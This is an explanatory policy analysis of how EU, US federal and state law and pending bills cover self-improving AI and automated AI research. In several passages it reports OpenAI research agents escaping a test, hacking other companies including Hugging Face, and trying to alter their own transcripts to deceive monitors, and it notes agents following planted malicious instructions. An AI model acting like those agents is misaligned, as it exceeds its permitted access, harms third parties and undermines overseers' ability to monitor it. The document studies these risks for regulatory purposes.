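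The Commission could argue that the tests became real-world tests, which are not exempt, when the agents reached real systems. But "real-world testing" more naturally describes a trial that the company has planned. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove the exemption, and the Commission would still have to show that Article 2(1) applied.

Its case is stronger if a court considers the Act's purpose. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. It would be strange for a law against systemic risks to stop applying because the company had not intended the danger to spread outside it.

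Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Commission's AI Office had meanwhile found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. On 9 October it also convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The meeting is one of the few signs that officials were considering the two subjects together.

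The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest company with a duty to report incidents will leave some out.

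As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported that it was planning proceedings that could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An implementing regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, has governed such proceedings since 10 August. It gives companies access to the file and lets them respond in writing to preliminary findings.

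Bloomberg's sources described another legal theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory looks easier to defend than the comparison with an escaped virus. Both companies sell models in Europe and have signed the code, so the Commission could argue that they had to assess risks properly throughout the development of any model they later sold. It would not have to prove that an escape, or internal use in general, counts as placing a model on the market.

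The Commission's choice of legal theory would affect how far the Act covers self-improving AI. If the Commission relied on its September position that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, and won, the Act could cover research models while they were still in use. The theory about escapes would cover only agents that escaped and affected the EU market, and the theory about risk assessment would cover only models with some connection to a later sale. Neither of these two theories would cover a company that automated its research without an accident and kept the resulting models internal.

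## What did the US AI Safety Institute ask of developers, and what replaced it?

The US AI Safety Institute could publish guidance and test a model if the developer agreed, but it had no power to demand documents, fine a company or delay a release. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for measurement standards than for regulation, and Congress never passed a law giving the institute its own powers.

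For almost 15 months, the federal government required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department, but the institute did not enforce this requirement. The requirement is easy to confuse with the institute's work because both were part of President Joe Biden's AI policy. On its first day, Donald Trump's administration cancelled the order that imposed the requirement, and it renamed the institute less than five months later.

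### The duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". An executive order normally directs government agencies, so a duty on private companies needed another legal basis. The Mercatus Center notes that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence.

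Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data rather than learning from human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

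- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards that stop customers from using these abilities. The examples do not include automating AI research. It could still count, because the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, but someone would have to argue that doing AI research is a task that seriously threatens security or public safety.

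The definition has no compute threshold, and a company might not know before training whether its model would be dangerous. The order therefore set interim reporting thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change.

| | 2023 order | Rule proposed in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Capacity of a computing cluster | At least 10^20 operations per second | At least 10^20 operations per second |
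| Network speed within the cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | At least 300 gigabits per second |

The order's general threshold was ten times the EU's, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model reached less than 40% of it. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of the protein model ESM3, at about 10^24, would have exceeded it.

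The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each performs about 10^15 operations per second. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. By watching clusters as well as models, the government could learn who was able to train a very large model before training began.

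Companies had to report their training plans, the security around their models, who owned the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST had written guidance on these tests, companies had to report any results on subjects listed in the order, including the possibility of "self-replication or propagation". A company that had tested whether its model could copy itself had to tell the government what it found. The list did not include models that train other models or do AI research.

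Even so, the duty had one advantage over the EU AI Act for anyone worried about self-improvement. It applied to companies training a model, whether or not they planned to release it, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers would still have had to report.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly administers export controls, tried to make the order's reporting requirement a permanent regulation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have added the new reports to the bureau's existing surveys of the defence industry.

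Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the reports would have had to cover companies' plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent further questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) lists development activities, cybersecurity and red-team results among the subjects. Companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

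These subjects would not have required a company to say how much of its research AI was doing, but the follow-up questions could have been more useful. If a company reported plans for two very large training runs in six months, after one in the previous year, an official could have asked why the pace had changed, and the company would have had to answer.

The rule was still a draft when Biden left office, and the department never finalised it. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could probably ask companies for similar information without a new law. It could restore the duty quickly, but a successor could cancel it just as fast.

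### What the guidance asked for

Compliance with the institute's requests was always voluntary. Its main request was that developers follow a set of guidelines called NIST AI 800-1, which went through two public drafts.

The first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024), asked developers to pursue seven objectives, beginning before a model existed. They should estimate the planned model's capabilities by comparing it with similar models, and describe who might misuse it and how. They should then decide how much risk they would accept, protect the model from theft, test it, release it only once the risk was under control, and keep watching for misuse afterwards. The seventh objective was to tell the public and other interested parties how they were doing this.

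The document was voluntary, but some of its recommendations were demanding. A developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft was within its own limits. Red teams should consist of outside experts with no conflicts of interest. If no practical safeguard was good enough, it might be appropriate not to develop the model.

Industry thought the draft expected too much of an immature science. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance on carrying them out. The institute had itself written in the draft that the link between a measured capability and real harm was often unclear, and that nobody had effective ways to tell whether safeguards would work in practice.

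The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, days before the change of administration. It had the same number of objectives as the first and added appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks, but much of the wording was softer.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
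| Acceptable risk | Set a limit for each way the model might be misused | Match safeguards to capabilities, considering costs and benefits |
| Theft | Halt or adjust development until the risk is within the limit | Halt or adjust development on learning that the risk has risen |
| Release | Release only when the risk is adequately managed | Decide whether to change or delay the release if it is not |
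| Last resort | Possibly do not develop the model | Delay development if necessary |

NIST (2025) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March. By then the order that had called for the guidelines no longer existed.

Both drafts list misuse scenarios involving weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, but neither lists AI research automation. The closest example is in an appendix to the second draft, where a model receives training data and must produce a trained model, which testers score on unseen data. The institute included this only to illustrate a test format.

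The omission follows from the guidelines' subject, misuse risk, which the institute defined as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A company that has its own model design the next one is not misusing it in this sense. A developer could follow all seven objectives, secure the model against thieves and hostile users, and still let it run the entire research programme. The second draft recommends logging what employees do with the riskiest models, but it considers only people as insider threats, whereas the EU code also counts the model itself as a possible one.

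MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, welcomed the first draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). But it said that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The AI Safety Institute kept the second draft focused on misuse and stated in a footnote that accidental harms were outside its scope.

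The appendix on cyber risk contains a calculation that also works for researchers who hand part of their job to AI, but the institute applied it only to hackers. If a model takes over a task that uses 20% of a hacker's time, the hacker can carry out 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks, an increase of 25%. The institute warned that the real effect could be smaller if each new target is harder to attack, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

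Fast progress would also undermine the first step in the guidelines, in which developers are meant to forecast a model's abilities from "proxy models", similar models already in use. The more a new model differs from its predecessors, the less developers can learn from them, and a company whose AI has just found a much better training method may have no good proxy. The second draft recommends more frequent testing during development when forecasts are uncertain, which is sensible here too.

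### "Other models with such capabilities"

A memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), came closer to addressing self-improving AI than the guidelines did. It contained instructions for federal agencies on handling AI in national security, which were binding on the institute but not on the companies.

Section 3.3(e)(i) gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to assess whether the models could:

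1. aid offensive cyber operations;
2. accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
3. autonomously carry out malicious behaviour;
4. "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities";
5. give rise to other risks that the institute identified.

The fourth item is about AI that builds AI, but the phrase "such capabilities" limits it, most naturally to the capabilities in the three items before it. On that reading, the item applies to an agent that can train a small model to break into banks, but not to one that can only make a translation model cheaper to train, however impressive the research.

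"Such capabilities" also does not refer to the fourth item itself, so that item does not cover recursive self-improvement as such. The ability to build models that are better at building models would matter only once one of the resulting models could hack, help make weapons or do harm on its own. But "such capabilities" could also mean all capabilities that "might pose a threat to national security", the wording in the preceding sentence. On that reading, an official who considered self-improvement a threat could have included it directly, or used the fifth item.

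The practical difference between the readings has probably shrunk, because general-purpose models that are good at programming also tend to be good at finding flaws in software. An AI system that can build a strong general-purpose model can therefore build one with at least the first capability on the list, even if nobody asked for that capability.

The bigger limitation is that the memorandum called for tests before public release, by which time a company may already have used the model in its own research for months. It also called for testing whether a model could build other models, but set no limit on what a company could do if its model passed.

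### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The companies also agreed to work with it on research into risks and how to reduce them. The institute planned to give them feedback jointly with what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute. The agreements did not let it block a release.

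The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The institutes published the results in November, and published results for OpenAI's o1 in December. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. For Claude, the institutes also tested how well its safeguards held up.

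The American institute tested AI development by asking Claude, acting as an agent, to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the greatest improvement people had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, and the best older model tested averaged 48%. The British institute used its own private software engineering tasks, on which Claude succeeded 66% of the time and the best older model 64%. In December, o1 performed about as well as the models the institutes compared it with.

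These were reasonable tests of whether a model could do small pieces of AI research, but real projects are longer and often have no clear score. A gain of nine points on a modest set of tasks is also weak evidence of a trend. The institutes presented the findings as preliminary and did not declare either model safe or unsafe.

The scale would probably be of little use for the models of 2026, because it gives full marks for matching the best human result, so two models that both exceed that result would get the same score. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models now do far better than people given the same amount of time on a task that involves speeding up the training of an AI model.

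### From safety institute to standards centre

Three days after revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI, Trump signed a new order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The review covered the October 2024 memorandum because it carried out an instruction in Biden's order.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. The new name dropped the word "safety", but CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with companies, test their models and help NIST write guidelines.

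Its new remit differed in three ways. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence. It was also to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation the department considered burdensome, presumably including some European rules.

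CAISI's remit lists almost the same risks as the memorandum's general instructions on testing, which named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The remit omits autonomy, the category that tests of AI research would most naturally fall under. It gives its risks only as examples, so CAISI may still test for autonomy. But the word "demonstrable" makes this harder to justify, because nobody has yet demonstrated the danger of an AI system corrupting its successor, or of an intelligence explosion.

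CAISI's published work soon reflected the new priorities. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks and reported that the Chinese models were weaker and less secure. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The benchmarks included software engineering, but the evaluation did not test whether any of the models could speed up AI research.

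CAISI can run tests without publishing them, and its agreements with companies cover unreleased models, so outsiders cannot be sure what it examines. As far as the public record shows, it has not issued guidance on research automation. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still recommending that it develop guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI capabilities.

### The order of June 2026

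A year after the renaming, Trump gave the government a larger role in examining new models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns computer security, including a clearing house through which agencies and companies can coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 deals with unreleased AI models.

It told officials to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying and for defending sensitive government systems, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works in this order:

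1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases the model to other trusted partners, which it has selected together with the government. These are meant to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Fist and colleagues give the arrangement as an example of how defenders can get to use a new model before attackers do.

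Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to require a licence or any other government permission before a company develops or releases a model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days instead of 30, and describes the final version as more favourable to industry. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May.

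The trigger improves on the 2023 order in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do and so can cover a capable model trained with little compute. However, the threshold is set through a classified process, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it is sensible. The trigger also covers only hacking ability. A model that could run a company's research but was poor at hacking would not qualify, though this combination is unlikely because both depend heavily on programming.

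For self-improving AI, the larger gap is again internal deployment. The 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, so it would not apply to a model that the company never released. A developer can involve the government earlier by asking about a model still under development, but doing so is voluntary.

The order does not name CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and requires them to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST, may well contribute, but an intelligence agency decides which models matter. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute had been the main point of contact for AI developers, while the NSA handled classified cyber tests.

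The June 2026 order does not name self-improvement or research automation, and neither do CAISI's remit or the lists of risks in both drafts of the misuse guidelines. The 2023 order named self-replication, which is a different activity. Only the 2024 memorandum asked officials to find out whether AI could build other AI, and it treated this ability mainly as a route to hacking, weapons and malicious behaviour.

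### Too small and too dependent

Most of CAISI's critics want it to do more. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year in mid-2025 and calls this roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart has. The comparison is loose because the memo's figure for the British institute, £100 million, is its initial funding rather than an annual budget, but the gap is large on any reasonable count. The memo adds that NIST's offices are reportedly "crumbling".

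The memo proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Fist and colleagues want Congress to provide at least $84 million a year, which is more than eight times the 2025 budget but towards the lower end of the memo's range.

Much of the set-up cost would go toward secure computers. Some tests require the model's weights, and a government building that held the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The federation wants a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by hostile states. It argues that without one, CAISI could not hold a company's weights safely, which would severely limit what CAISI could test.

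The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for evaluation, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its 405-billion-parameter model. The estimate may be too low for testing whether a model can do AI research, because evaluators need chips for the model's experiments as well as for the model itself. Results from small experiments also may not show what the same model could do with a company's full cluster.

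More funding would not make CAISI independent. It relies on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to take part next time. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a result, but any tester in that position has a reason to avoid offending companies. CAISI also depends on the administration in office. Because no statute fixed its name, priorities or attitude to regulation, a commerce secretary was able to change all three with a single announcement. The federation notes that members of both parties had introduced bills to establish CAISI in law, which would make such changes harder.

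Both proposals would also give CAISI more direct access to decision-makers. Fist and colleagues want it to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The federation would make CAISI's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, able to warn them of an emergency without going through the Commerce Department. This might matter a great deal if research sped up suddenly, since a warning that took two months to reach the president could be out of date. It would do less for CAISI's independence, because a director who advises the president every week would be under pressure to please the president as well.

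### Should the work stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gave the institute access to models quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic let it examine unreleased models less than a year after it was set up, without a law or a court case. The federation, which is critical of the current arrangements, credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations and strong credibility in industry and government. Engineers may also speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer.

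Another argument against binding rules is that nobody knows enough to write good ones. The institute admitted in both drafts of its guidelines that results on one task may not carry over to another that looks similar. A law that required companies to pass particular tests could keep weak tests in use for years, whereas CAISI can replace a voluntary test as soon as a better one exists. Fist and colleagues also advise against creating a regulatory apparatus that is "likely to be misused". A president who wanted to punish a company would be tempted to use a licensing power over AI models to do it.

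But they also say that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and a voluntary scheme can easily do that. If one developer gives the government 30 days with a new model and its rival does not, the rival reaches its customers a month earlier. The scheme works as long as the benefits of cooperating, such as free expert testing and goodwill in Washington, outweigh the delay.

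Companies probably gain enough from CAISI's tests for cyber and biological risks to take part, because they don't want their products to cause a disaster and government experts know things about attackers that they don't. A company gains less from a test of research automation, because it knows far more about the subject than CAISI does. The results would also reveal how quickly the company is progressing, which is among its most valuable secrets.

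As a middle course, the federation suggests that the White House study whether existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, already allow the government to demand incident reports, access to models for safety tests, or information about large computing clusters, and then ask Congress to fill the gaps. The proposal is partly modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash but does not license aircraft. Some bills in Congress would go further and give the Commerce Department binding powers.

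## What do US state laws and bills in Congress say about self-improving AI?

California and New York have passed laws that cover a developer's internal use of its own models, which is how the leading companies automate most of their research. Neither law mentions research automation. One bill in Congress would require companies to report it in some circumstances, and the sponsors of two others want to ban forms of it. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

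### The laws in California and New York

California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026.

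Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet binding in December 2026.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

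Both laws apply to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later training of that model. Biden's cancelled order used the same threshold. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test is poorly suited to self-improving AI because a start-up could raise billions of dollars, spend it all on automated research and sell nothing. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell either state about the risks of using its AI internally.

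### What counts as a catastrophic risk

According to the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

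- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes risks from a model's development, storage or use as well as its release, so it clearly covers internal use, whereas the EU AI Act is unclear on this point.

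Faster research is not on the list, so the law applies to it only if a company connects it to one of the three items. The connection is easiest for loss of control. A research agent that corrupted its successor's training could lead to a model that evades its developer, though the company would still have to foresee a single incident of the required size. The items on weapons and cyberattacks partly cover dangerous capabilities that arrive before the defences against them. Concentration of power is not covered, because a company that gains an unassailable lead over its rivals may never cause an "incident", and both laws exclude falls in share value from property damage.

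### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Neither law defines "extensively", but any ordinary reading would cover a model that does much of a company's research.

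Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is the closest either law comes to monitoring research automation. A summary could be quite informative if the company believes that automation makes its models harder to control, but otherwise the company can leave the subject out. The laws do not specify what an assessment must measure.

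The transparency report, which contains more detail about a particular model, is due only when the company makes the model available to outsiders, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one.

New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's mainly in how the state enforces it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
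|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one occurred |
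| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, whereas the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is at least 3%.

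New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the law, a power that could matter more than the fines. It may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples concern incidents and frameworks, but the office isn't limited to those. It could plausibly require large developers to report what share of their research AI does, without waiting for the legislature. A developer might challenge such a rule as going too far beyond catastrophic risk.

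California's whistleblower section protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

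Fist and colleagues say, correctly, that these protections could apply to automated research when an employee reasonably believes it creates a catastrophic danger. But the section covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who supervises research agents may not have that responsibility, despite knowing better than anyone how much the agents do. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation, but heavy automation is not itself a violation.

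The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add federal protection for employees who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public.

### Would the state laws have revealed the OpenAI incident?

Fist and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies.

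The texts support the first conclusion. The second is true of New York simply because its law was not in force in July 2026. Whether it is true of California depends on the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. A third part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the attack on Hugging Face was far below that scale.

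The remaining part, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, which looks like an attempt to deceive whoever was monitoring them, and the company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could have argued that a failed cover-up did not. Fist and colleagues are probably right about how a company would read the law, though a regulator could reasonably have disagreed.

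Even if a report had been filed, the public would have learned little from it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

Despite the gap, Fist and colleagues would let companies choose whether to publish how much research they automate. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

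### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the mildest of the federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* cites AI systems "accelerating their own development" as one reason for the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

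The bill would require covered developers to report certain events and capabilities to the commerce secretary within seven days, but it would not slow their work. The secretary would decide which models and developers are covered, using thresholds based on capability or other measures. The requirement is not limited to models on sale, and a capability threshold could include a model that took little compute to train.

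The list of things to report includes research automation. The relevant paragraph of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has three conditions:

1. There is evidence that the model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to do something.
2. That ability is to materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI.
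3. The developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

Fist and colleagues' account of the bill makes the reporting duty look stronger than it is, because it quotes the first two conditions but leaves out the third. Under that condition, a company that sincerely thinks its automated research is safe does not have to report anything.

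The word "unprompted" may exclude even more. People prompt nearly all AI research automation, for example by giving an agent a goal that it works towards for an hour or a week. If any instruction from a person counts as a prompt, a company could automate its entire research department without ever meeting the first condition. The bill does not define the word, and the drafters may have meant only that nobody had prompted the model for each step, or that testers had not coaxed the ability out of it. The bill's paragraphs on cyberattacks and weapons contain no such condition, so a model's ability to hack would be reportable even if it appeared only when prompted.

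The commerce secretary could fix this by rule, since the bill lets the secretary add other capabilities related to serious harm. The bill also covers some related behaviour without the condition, such as a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist modification or gain unauthorised access to systems.

Failing to report could cost a company up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The bill also protects companies that do report, by barring anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in court and any government from using the information in it to regulate the developer. This should make companies more candid, but it limits what officials could do with a report that research was speeding up. They could still act to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to security or public safety, though a court might have to decide whether a particular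 action did that or regulated the developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it pending before the same committee. The bill reuses much of SB 53, including nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and adds outside inspection and a power to stop development.

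The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three groups by their revenue and their AI spending over the previous three years.

| Group | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Incident reports, and a transparency report on each new release |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly audit and reports on internal use |
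| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than the states', so it covers more companies that spend heavily on research before they sell much. A company with no revenue would still not have to report on internal use.

The bill would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than California does, counting theft of the weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

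For research automation, the outside assessments might be more useful than the reports. A very large developer would have to give a licensed organisation access to its records, staff and systems, and the assessment would have to cover internal use. With that access, the organisation could find out how much of the developer's research was being done by AI, even if the developer had not mentioned it. The organisation would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities undermined an earlier finding that the risk was acceptable.

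The assessor's response to the finding is less certain. The bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given how likely and how large each is. A company could count the cures and inventions it expects from automated research as benefits, and that estimate would be hard to disprove.

Section 8 goes further than any law now in force in the United States. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

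The developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the provisional order lapses on day 45, so the secretary has five days to issue a final order before the developer is free to resume.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. To issue an order, the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe of the listed kinds was present or impending, so faster research would not be enough by itself. Such a finding would be difficult to support because the dangers of faster research may not appear until several models later.

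One clause deals directly with AI that builds AI. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model also applies to any later model "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the first. A company could not evade the order by having a suspended model write the training data for a replacement. But the clause would seem not to apply if the suspended model instead designed the replacement's architecture and wrote its training code, because the replacement would not have been trained on the suspended model's outputs. The secretary could still name the replacement in the order if the government learned that it existed.

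*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new Commerce official in charge would have an unprepared and underpowered staff. It also points out that this official could raise the bill's 10^26 threshold but never lower it. The second criticism is serious for self-improving AI because the bill tells the official to take account of better algorithms when setting the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If automated research made training ten times more efficient, a model with today's frontier capabilities could fall below the threshold, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it.

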